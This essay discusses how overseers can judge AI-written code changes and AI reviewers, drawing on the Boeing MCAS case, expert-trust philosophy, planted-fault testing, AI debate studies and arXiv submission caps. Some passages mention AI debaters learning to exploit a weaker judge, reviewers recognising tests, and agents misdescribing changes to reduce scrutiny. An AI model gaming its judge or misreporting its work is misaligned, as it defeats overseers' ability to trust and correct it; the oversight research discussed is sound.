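| FAA official responsible for the manual | The request to remove MCAS | Knowledge of the redesign |

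Boeing repeatedly recorded the simulator result in internal documents but didn't share it with the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had been unaware of it, Courthouse News reported. So nobody at the FAA could consider three facts together: MCAS had become more powerful, it relied on one sensor, and a pilot who reacted slowly could lose control of the aircraft.

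Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the expanded version of MCAS many times and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. This and the engineers' account can both be true, because information given to one part of an agency may not reach the people who need it. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that Boeing had delivered information about MCAS in fragments to disconnected groups.

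The committee's staff blame "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. The Department of Transportation's inspector general puts more weight on weak guidance and poor communication. That office concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the authorized representatives were independent enough. Independence alone would not have solved the problem, since even an independent engineer can't judge a test result they don't know about.

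Someone who doesn't understand aerodynamics could still notice two warning signs here. One is an overseer handing back decisions it had chosen to keep, especially just before a deadline. The other is a safety document that describes an older version of the product. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to cover the expanded MCAS.

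Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited circumstances, so the FAA did not emphasize it or review it in more detail, according to an inspector general's report quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An overseer of AI agents takes a similar risk if it relies on an agent's own description of a code change to decide how closely people should review it. For the redesigned 737 MAX, the FAA kept the authority to decide whether the design changes met its rules, HSToday reports.

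The comparison with AI is weaker in two ways. Boeing wanted to avoid costly pilot training, whereas an agent that describes a change badly may have no such motive. The FAA also mostly saw what Boeing gave it, while a company can usually open every file its agent wrote and every test it ran. The company can therefore find a fact missing from the agent's description, but someone still needs to know to look for it.

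### Trust that goes beyond a reviewer's field

A security specialist who reads the installment change and writes "looks good to me" may mean only that card numbers are safe, but the overseer may take it to mean that the late fees are also legal. This mistake is easy to make because people who don't know a subject have trouble telling where a specialist's knowledge of it ends.

Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that experts also rely on authority, especially when a claim crosses from one field into another. The physics paper Hardwig discusses had 99 authors, all experimentalists, and none could have worked out the changes to theory that their result might require. Willard also warns that deference tends to close off debate, so a mistake in a claim that spans two fields may go unchallenged in both.

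The overseer can check whether each conclusion in a report stays within what the reviewer says they examined. If a security report calls the whole change ready for release, the overseer should ask who checked the aspects other than security.

A person's job title or degree gives a rough idea of what they know. An AI reviewer will comment on security, tax and consumer law in the same confident tone, and its abilities can vary even within one task. In Song's test, for example, GPT-5.4 was much better at catching factual errors than at catching missing functions. An overseer therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer good at one job is also good at a related one.

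### Everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Adding overseers can reduce the total amount of checking. Aghion and Tirole consider several superiors who share the benefit of a good decision equally. Each does all the work of their own research but gets only part of the benefit, and the work is wasted if another superior has already found the answer.

Suppose the cost of research rises with the square of a superior's chance of learning the truth, and a superior working alone would choose an 80% chance. If two superiors share the benefit and the subordinate's behavior doesn't change, each chooses a chance of about 29%, so the chance that at least one learns the truth falls from 80% to 49%.

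This depends on how the required effort rises. If each overseer can easily reach a 50% chance but can't go any higher, two together reach 75%. Extra overseers are therefore more useful when each has run out of time or expertise than when each is saving effort.

Reviewers may also skip a check without any such calculation, because they believe it is somebody else's job. An overseer can find these gaps by asking each reviewer to list what they checked and comparing the lists with the parts of the change. If three people approved the installment change and none of them lists the refund program, nobody has taken responsibility for checking it.

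AI reviewers don't save themselves work in the way people do, so the economic argument applies poorly to them. But human reviewers may have reason to do less when an AI is also reviewing, and they may assume it read files it never opened. They could learn from a log which files the AI opened, but not whether it checked them.

### When the overseer loses the skill to judge

An overseer who defers for years may become unable to do anything else. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". A machine does the routine work and a person steps in when it fails, but the person no longer gets the practice that stepping in requires. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites Bainbridge's paper among works showing that automation often erodes people's ability to catch what a machine misses.

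In code review, new reviewers may learn how a program works by checking the routine changes that AI can approve. If a company leaves its people only the hardest cases, it could have nobody to replace its current experts in ten years.

The overseer may not notice this loss of competence. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work with AI in which fluent assistance made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Asking reviewers whether they still feel competent is therefore a poor check. A better check is to have them review a few changes each month without AI and compare what they find with their earlier results. A reviewer who used to send specialists specific objections but now only asks whether a change is safe may also be losing the ability to judge the answer.

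Losing a skill hardly matters when its replacement is reliable, as calculators are for long division. AI reviewers are less predictable, and an update can change which faults they miss. An overseer who can still follow the argument might notice such a change. Otherwise, the overseer is like Hardwig's layperson, who can question an expert's motives but must let the expert judge whether an objection is good.

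## How can an overseer judge specialists whose work it cannot follow?

Imagine that two specialists disagree about the installment change. One says it is safe to release, and the other says it could expose customers' card numbers. The overseer doesn't know enough about security to tell who is right.

Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that it need not be. An overseer who lacks the specialists' reasons for their conclusions can still have good reasons to trust one specialist more than another. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by others, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

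### Five kinds of evidence

A novice can rarely check the technical claims in an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert has answered every objection while the other has left several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign that the first has greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. They are even weaker evidence when they come from an AI reviewer, which is fluent about almost everything. An overseer could have the two specialists reply to each other in writing and then look for unanswered objections.

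Agreement between experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a change is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a reviewer approves 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones. An approval then makes the odds 3 to 1 that the change is safe. If an independent reviewer with the same record also approves it, the odds rise to 9 to 1. But if the second reviewer goes along with 80% of the first one's correct approvals and 80% of the mistaken ones, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Goldman shows that this is true whatever the percentage, as long as it is the same for both. A second approval raises the odds only if it is more likely when the first was right than when it was wrong. A reviewer who agrees with 90% of the first one's correct approvals and 60% of the mistaken ones raises the odds to 4.5 to 1.

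Because AI reviewers often make the same mistakes, several approvals from them may be worth little more than one. An overseer can ask for a second opinion that is partly independent of the first, and Goldman describes two ways to get one. The second expert can work from separate evidence, or can look for objections the first overlooked and agree only after answering them.

Appraisals include degrees, licenses and ratings from other experts. Goldman sees them as another form of agreement, because authorities certify people who have learned the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for an AI reviewer is a test score. An overseer should ask who ran the test and whether the test material resembled the work that needs checking.

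To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so sponsorship may not explain the whole gap. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because a second opinion from the same field will have it too. An overseer should find out what each reviewer gains from an approval and get at least one opinion from somebody who gains nothing.

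Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, because those answers become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An overseer can ask reviewers for predictions that a non-specialist can check after release, such as "this change will make the checkout page half a second slower".

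Track records accumulate slowly when failures are rare. If a reviewer approves 100 changes and none causes a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A reviewer who gets only easy changes will also have a better record than one who gets hard ones.

### Fields where only an expert can recognize an expert

In some fields, the right answer never becomes obvious to a novice. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, contrasts these with fields such as car repair, where the owner can tell whether the car starts. Most people can't judge particle physics directly, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physicists. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has no test that outsiders can use and no link to a field that has one. He suggests morality and art as likely examples.

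AI systems produce some work that is easier to test than the rest. Customers can see whether a billing program charges them twice. Weak encryption may look the same as strong encryption until somebody attacks it, but an overseer can hire people to attack it. There may be no such test for an AI-written argument about what a hospital owes its poorest patients.

An overseer with some knowledge of a field has reason to think a specialist knows more if the specialist keeps producing arguments that the overseer comes to find better than their own. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are useless as advisers, because anyone able to recognize one wouldn't need the advice. Nguyen disagrees, since most people who seek advice already know something about the subject. For instance, a student can compare an adviser's arguments with their own.

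People with mistaken views may choose experts who share them and then become more confident. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and points out that it can trap honest, careful people. The same could happen with AI reviewers. If a manager wrongly believes that short code is always good code and adjusts an AI reviewer until its verdicts seem sensible, the reviewer will probably confirm the belief.

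*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, arguing that judging the experts' reliability won't dependably give a novice a better-justified view. This objection is serious when the novice has only credentials and debating performance to go on, but weaker when an organization can test a reviewer on hundreds of cases with known answers.

### Making a reviewer's word worth something

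An overseer can change the conditions under which reviewers report, whereas Goldman's novice mostly takes the experts as they are. According to Lupia (2004), without outside forces a speaker persuades only listeners who believe that the speaker knows the subject and shares their interests. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) shows how legislators can learn even from advisers they have no personal reason to trust. Penalties for lying, visible and demanding effort, and the chance of verification all help, as they do when Congress relies on complaints about government agencies.

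Visible effort is weaker evidence when it comes from an AI, which can write a twenty-page report for almost nothing.

Lupia and McCubbins wrote about legislators, so the following rules for reviewers are inferences.

| Condition | Rule for human reviewers | What differs for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Test them on changes like the ones they will review | Test each task separately, and again after every update |
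| Shared interests | Never let someone whose team is waiting for a change give the only approval | Measure how often the AI approves changes known to be bad |
| Penalty for false reports | Record who approved what, and withdraw approval rights from people who approve without reading | The penalty has to fall on the supplier, for example through a lost contract |
| Costly effort | Ask for evidence that takes real work to produce | Ignore the length of the report, and ask for a test that others can run |
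| Chance of verification | Recheck a random sample that reviewers can't predict | Recheck more, because a repeat review takes no human time |

Whoever does the rechecking also has to be credible. According to Lupia and McCubbins, a verifier must know the subject and have a reason to reveal the truth. A known opponent of the first adviser can qualify. They argue that ordinary members of the British Parliament have few such verifiers, while members of the US Congress have many because two chambers, the president and rival committees compete for control. British members also find it harder to act on what they learn, since their party controls whether they can stand again. An overseer is in a similar position if it learns that a change is bad but has no power to stop it.

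Even occasional rechecks can deter a reviewer from skipping the reading. Suppose skipping a review saves 15 minutes, and getting caught means 480 minutes of extra work. If a recheck always exposes a skipped review, rechecking just over 3% of reviews is enough to make skipping lose more time than it saves, on average. But when a change has no faults, a recheck can't distinguish a reviewer who read it from one who approved it unread. If only one change in ten has faults, the overseer would have to recheck about 31% of reviews. It can avoid most of that work by including some changes with faults it already knows about.

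### Planting faults

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, somebody puts known faults into copies of real changes, mixes the copies in with the day's work, and counts how many of the faults the reviewer reports. Airport security does the same with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices.

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted faults, a rate of 75%. With only 40 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 86%. If the reviewer also reports 12 real faults in the same changes, the overseer can estimate that the changes contained 16 real faults (12/0.75), of which the reviewer missed four.

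This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewer catches only 40% of real faults, there were about 30 and 18 got through. Planted faults are often small edits, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, which may stand out more than a refund program that is correct by itself but out of date. The mix of planted faults also affects the measured catch rate, because GPT-5.4 caught factual errors far more often than missing functions in Song's test. Its catch rate would have been about 54% on a test with nine factual errors for every missing function, and about 40% on a test with equal numbers of each. An overseer should therefore keep a separate rate for each type of fault.

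An overseer can test reviewers more realistically by putting old changes that later caused failures back in the queue, without the later fixes. But people eventually noticed those faults, so they are a poor guide to faults that nobody notices. Human reviewers may also remember the changes, and an AI reviewer may have seen them in its training data or recognize that it is being tested.

The test also needs some sound changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. Testing takes up review capacity too. If four of the 80 changes that the five human reviewers read each day are tests, testing takes 5% of their time, and giving each reviewer 40 tests takes 50 working days. An AI reviewer can take hundreds of tests in an afternoon. For both kinds of reviewer, somebody has to make sure that the planted faults never reach users.

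### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

An overseer can also estimate the number of missed faults without planting any. Two reviewers check the same output for the same kinds of fault without seeing each other's findings, and the overseer counts how many faults both found. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

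Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20 faults, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If so, the second reviewer's 15 faults are half of the total, so the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so an estimated five remain unseen.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the output contains 50 faults, but 20 are of a kind that neither reviewer can recognize. The reviewers could still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and the overseer would estimate that five remain when the true number is 25.

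Song's test contained 150 planted errors, so it shows the size of this problem. Claude found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. This overlap gives an estimated total of 102 errors, which suggests that the two reviewers missed 17, but they missed 65. An overseer who uses two AI reviewers should therefore treat the estimate as closer to a minimum.

Reviewers with different assignments produce the opposite error, an estimated total that is far too high. A security specialist and a tax specialist, for example, may find many faults but have almost none in common. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. In the first example, if the reviewers had shared 12 faults instead of 10, the estimated number of unseen faults would be only two. If they had shared eight, it would be about 10.

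### Letting two AI systems argue

Planted faults and double review measure how good reviewers are in general, whereas *debate* is meant to help an overseer evaluate a particular output. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI.

The judge doesn't need to read everything, because each debater can point to the part that matters. If one debater says the installment change is ready, the other can quote the line that refunds the full price and the line that charges $50 a month. The judge then compares two lines instead of reading 10,000. Debaters can show the judge evidence as well as give a verdict, unlike the opposed experts in the theory of legislative committees. The main theoretical worry is that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that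 the judge can't find the flaw.

The earliest experiments gave mixed results. In Irving's test, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% when two debaters chose them. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who simply chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help.

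Later researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2024, with AI debaters. With debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without the text or a debate. But Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer directly.

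Debate may therefore be better at finding evidence than at helping a judge understand it. That could still be valuable to an overseer who is allowed to see every line but has only 20 hours for 100 hours of reading.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. In its human experiments, 507 participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. Among those who then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

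These judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

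AI judges gained less. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a form of debate closer to code review. One AI solves a programming or logic problem and defends its answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers compared this process with and without the critic, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

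In three of the pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones. These judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference, and it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer much less often when it had a critic's opinion, and summarized that opinion instead.

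Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the problems all had answers that a computer could check. But Elasky and colleagues propose a test that an overseer could run before relying on a critic, which checks whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The overseer could use planted faults to answer both questions. They also found that rebuttals added no measurable benefit. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources, so an overseer may not need a full debate.

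Debate can also go wrong when developers use it to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A judge that has worked well for a year may therefore need new tests after the debaters are next trained. Another study that year, however, found that debate training made a model less likely to exploit flaws in how developers score it, compared with a standard method of training on AI feedback.

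### Judging the procedure instead of the substance

Courts have long had to review experts they can't fully understand. US government agencies decide technical questions such as how much of a pollutant is safe, and judges hear challenges to those decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during the Supreme Court's deliberations on a 1984 pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

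Judges can review an agency's decision by checking how the agency reached it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons for AI from this part of administrative law. An agency must give reasons for its decision and consider the whole record. The reasons must be the ones it acted on, not justifications its lawyers thought of later. Lawyers call a demanding version of this check "hard look" review.

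In 1983, the US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had dropped the rule because it doubted that the belts would save many lives. The Court overturned the decision, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The justices didn't need to know how many lives airbags would save to see that the agency had skipped an obvious alternative.

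An overseer can check a specialist's report without understanding the work itself. Suppose a tester notes that refunds might be wrong for customers who have paid only some installments, and the specialist's report approves the change without mentioning refunds. The overseer can send the report back because it doesn't address the tester's concern. It can also compare the files that the report covers with the files that changed, and check that the specialist recorded its reasons before approving the change.

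Legislatures use procedure too. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Public comments on proposed rules also bring in knowledge the agency may lack. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. For example, an AI might do the research behind a safety threshold while an accountable person decides whether to accept it. He calls the analysis preliminary and warns that parts of administrative law don't fit AI.

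Good procedure doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In the later article, Caputo points out that courts often ask whether a decision is plausible instead of whether it is right. Procedures also take a lot of time and work. A recent change to one number in the US limits on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. An overseer who demanded a full record for each of 400 code changes a day would have even less time to read code.

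Another problem is that an AI can write a convincing reason for almost any decision, even when that reason played no part in it. Caputo's earlier paper suggests that researchers may eventually be able to check an AI's stated reasons by examining its internal workings or its written reasoning, which nobody can do with officials. His later article proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI tools. Agencies would keep a file on each tool's purpose, tests and versions, and a sufficiently important update would require a new legal process. An organization could likewise stop relying on an AI reviewer's old test results once the model has changed.

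### Who checks the checkers?

Every method so far relies on someone other than the overseer. A specialist chooses the planted faults, an expert decides whether two findings are the same, and an auditor tests the AI judge. Lupia and McCubbins acknowledge that relying on an informant raises the same problem as relying on the original expert. If every checker needs another checker, the overseer would seem to need an endless number of them.

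The main difficulty with layers of checkers is that a fault can pass through every layer if all the checkers have the same blind spot. The amount of work is a lesser problem. If each layer rechecks a tenth of what the layer below has checked, even an infinite number of layers would add only about 11% to the first layer's work (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on).

Checkers with opposing interests can watch one another, so nobody has to supervise them all. The two parties and two chambers of Congress do this to some extent. A company could reward one team for shipping changes and another for finding faults in them. But this doesn't help when both sides are missing the same knowledge, and the overseer still has to settle their disagreements.

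It is better to base trust in specialists on results that anyone can see. Goldman argues that once novices have used such results to confirm a few experts' abilities, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. An overseer who knows that 20 old changes caused outages can test a reviewer on those changes without understanding the code. If the reviewer does well, the overseer has some reason to let that reviewer choose the faults planted to test other reviewers.

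Judging specialists by results works for faults that eventually become visible, such as crashes and double charges. The results of a ten-year plan will come too late, so the overseer needs at least one person who can judge the plan directly. The overseer has to choose that person using weaker evidence, such as what they stand to gain and which objections they have left unanswered.

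## When is it better to limit the output or make it easier to check?

So far, the overseer has treated the 400 code changes a day as fixed. It could also accept fewer, or accept only work that takes less time to check.

### Why hiring reviewers may not be enough

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that when people can add output cheaply and review capacity grows slowly, review eventually becomes a formality unless the institution limits what it takes in. Naito has patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind, and sets four conditions:

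- Errors can do severe harm.
- No mechanical test can show whether the work is correct.
- A person or organization is accountable for the errors.
- Anyone may submit.

A company that runs its own agents doesn't meet the last condition, because it can switch some of them off, but the arithmetic still applies to it.

Suppose the reviewing workload grows by 30% a year and reviewers can currently handle twice what arrives. If capacity stays the same, the time until overload is

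ln(capacity ÷ workload) / ln(1 + growth rate) = ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Each doubling of the number of reviewers delays overload by another 2.6 years. Naito therefore puts more weight on slowing the growth of the workload. In this example, though, halving the growth rate to 15% extends the time until overload to only 5.0 years, slightly less than doubling the staff does. Slowing growth is better when overload is further off, and a limit that stops growth altogether prevents overload.

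Naito cites research showing that after patent examiners were promoted and had fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. But the firms that Chen and Stratton studied mostly kept reading and let the work wait, so overload can also cause delays.

### A cap and a price

Naito proposes a three-part system. The first part is a score that estimates how long a submission will take to review, using only things a program can count. For a patent application, these might be its length, its cited references and its claims, which define what the patent would protect. The program divides each count by the typical figure for the field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. An application with double the typical figure on each count would get a score of 8.

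Next, the institution fixes the total time its reviewers spend, say 100 hours a week, and carries over unfinished work. Finally, people who exceed a set score or a personal allowance must spend some of their own time before their submission joins the queue. In Naito's example, they wait at an office that checks their identity. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission with eight times the permitted score requires a sixteen-hour wait. Someone with 100,000 AI-written drafts would have to wait 100,000 separate times.

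Naito doesn't recommend waiting rooms, which would be hardest on people with disabilities and those in remote or poor places. The example only shows that an institution could limit demand for reviewers' time without judging content or favoring whoever has the most money. But rich applicants could still hire others to wait. If a submission is worth $10,000 and hiring someone to wait costs $30 an hour, only a wait of more than 333 hours would deter the applicant.

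Submitters can also learn to get around the score. In Naito's simulation, the full system postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. But if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, the system did better than hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the runs, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two years. A limit on submissions per person was more robust. It never did worse than hiring and training alone, as long as it took no resources away from review.

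These results follow from assumed growth rates, since nobody has tried the system. Even with the system, half of what people want reviewed exceeds capacity ten years into the median run, compared with 82% without it. The system's advantage is that the institution knows what it hasn't reviewed.

### Limiting the number

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has introduced a limit on numbers. Volunteer moderators check that papers meet basic standards before they appear. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced on arXiv's behalf that from October 1 each person may submit two papers per calendar month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich,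 who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers. Moderators spend so much time on these that good papers can wait days or weeks.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and it might have risen faster without the limit. The total doesn't show whether moderators now spend less time on the heaviest submitters.

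A limit on submissions per person doesn't cap the total, because more people can submit. In Naito's simulation, the total can at most double under such a limit, which is an optimistic assumption for an institution that accepts submissions from anyone.

The two-submission limit is hardest on people who have several good papers ready at once. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) points out that rejected submissions count toward it. Papers submitted by a co-author do not, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, which researchers who work alone can't do.

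A company could limit its agents to 80 changes a day, much as Meta caps the daily output of each runbook. It would lose the other 320 changes, but its teams could choose the 80 they need most, so it would probably lose much less than 80% of the value.

### Limiting size or scope

A size limit makes each item readable but doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount to read. If an agent splits a 10,000-line change into twenty changes of 500 lines, the overseer still needs 20 hours to read them all, but can accept some and reject others. A size limit causes the most difficulty for work that is large for a good reason, such as renaming something that appears in every file.

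Submitters may also move material into whatever the limit doesn't count. Naito cites research on the European Patent Office, which introduced fees for extra claims in 2008. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, applications have been getting longer for two decades. Firm limits can also face legal obstacles. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that normally allowed 25 claims per application, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

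A limit on scope excludes a whole type of work. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science category now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, turned away most papers on AI topics. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy.

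Moderators can apply a scope limit quickly because they only have to recognize the type of paper. But the limit keeps out good papers along with bad ones, and the whole loss falls on one group. For example, a useful survey of a fast-moving subject may be out of date by the time a journal accepts it. Authors can also get around the limit by presenting their work as another type of paper, much as drafters get around single-subject rules for bills.

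### Making submitters check first

Requiring submitters to check their own work can add checking as well as reduce output. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they clearly haven't checked. After the ban, their papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them, 404 Media reports. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover model-written instruction to fill in the real numbers.

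This high threshold protects honest authors, but it catches only careless ones, because an author who removes traces such as made-up references can still submit a paper that nobody has checked. A study described by The Next Web found that about one paper in 277 had at least one made-up reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv can enforce the rule at its scale.

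arXiv also asks other researchers to do some of the screening. Since January 2026, most first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An email address at a reputable institution used to be enough. The new rule is hardest on newcomers who don't know anyone in the field.

In a company, the duty to check output before review would fall on the people who run the agents. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey rated such checks as the most helpful remedy. But if each developer's agents produce more than that developer can read, the duty only moves the backlog from the reviewers to the developers.

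### When to hold work back

Whether to hold back unread work depends on what it is worth and how much harm it might do. Suppose a company's code changes are worth $200 each on average, and one unread change in 100 causes a failure that costs $30,000. The expected harm is $300 per change, so the company should hold back changes it can't read. If only one in 1,000 causes such a failure, the expected harm is $30, and holding changes back costs more than letting them through.

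A company can reason this way about its own code, but a public institution may have less freedom. Naito accepts that a limit on court filings per person would be far harder to justify, because access to a court is a right.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Overseers avoid this choice if they can make the work quick enough to check. Machine-checked proofs may save the most time. A person or an AI writes a precise statement and a series of logical steps to prove it, and a small program called a *proof checker* tests every step. Readers can ignore the steps and need to trust only the checker and the statement, including the definitions it relies on.

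The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs for software to check is one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents a step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof by Claude that is 13 million lines long. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need 26,000 hours to read it. People needed months to verify the original proof, which is 129 pages long. The theorem itself fits in a sentence: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2.

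Programmers can also prove statements about software, although this used to take experts years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use).

The researchers started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), they automatically converted these tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. The proofs cover every input up to 64 MB, while a fuzz test tries only some inputs. They run to about 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET also reports that Claude found hundreds of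 bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, where the tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs guarantee that, from each of these points, the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

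It therefore doesn't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never reach. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of chip, which run different compiled code. The proofs also don't show that a library gives the right results, so an image library that turned every photo upside down could pass.

### Reading the specification instead

The installment shop's refund program could also be proved never to crash, even though it refunds too much. To catch the fault, someone would have to require proof that a refund never exceeds what the customer has paid. An overseer who can't read code could judge whether that requirement is right, but a specialist would have to confirm that the formal version means the same thing.

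A set of statements like this is called a *specification*, and it can be wrong. If somebody copies "a refund equals the purchase price" from the shop's old rules, Claude could prove that the program follows this rule, and the customer would still get $200 after paying $100. A missing statement is harder to notice than a wrong one, and the proof checker won't detect the omission.

Specifications can also be long. Suppose the installment change needs 300 lines of formal statements about refunds, late fees, tax and so on, and each takes five times as long to read as a line of code. Reading them would take three hours, compared with 20 for the code. If the change needed 2,000 lines of statements, reading them would take as long as reading the code.

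Checking is easier when there is a published standard, because many people have already read it. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that data-compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. Most companies have no such standard for their refund rules, and nobody knows how to write a formal specification of a good ten-year plan.

### Merging code that nobody has read

Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Meta already lets RADAR approve low-risk changes without a human reviewer, though Meta doesn't require a proof that the code is correct. Anthropic's Code Review requires human review by default, and one company in Chen and Stratton's study required it after its outages.

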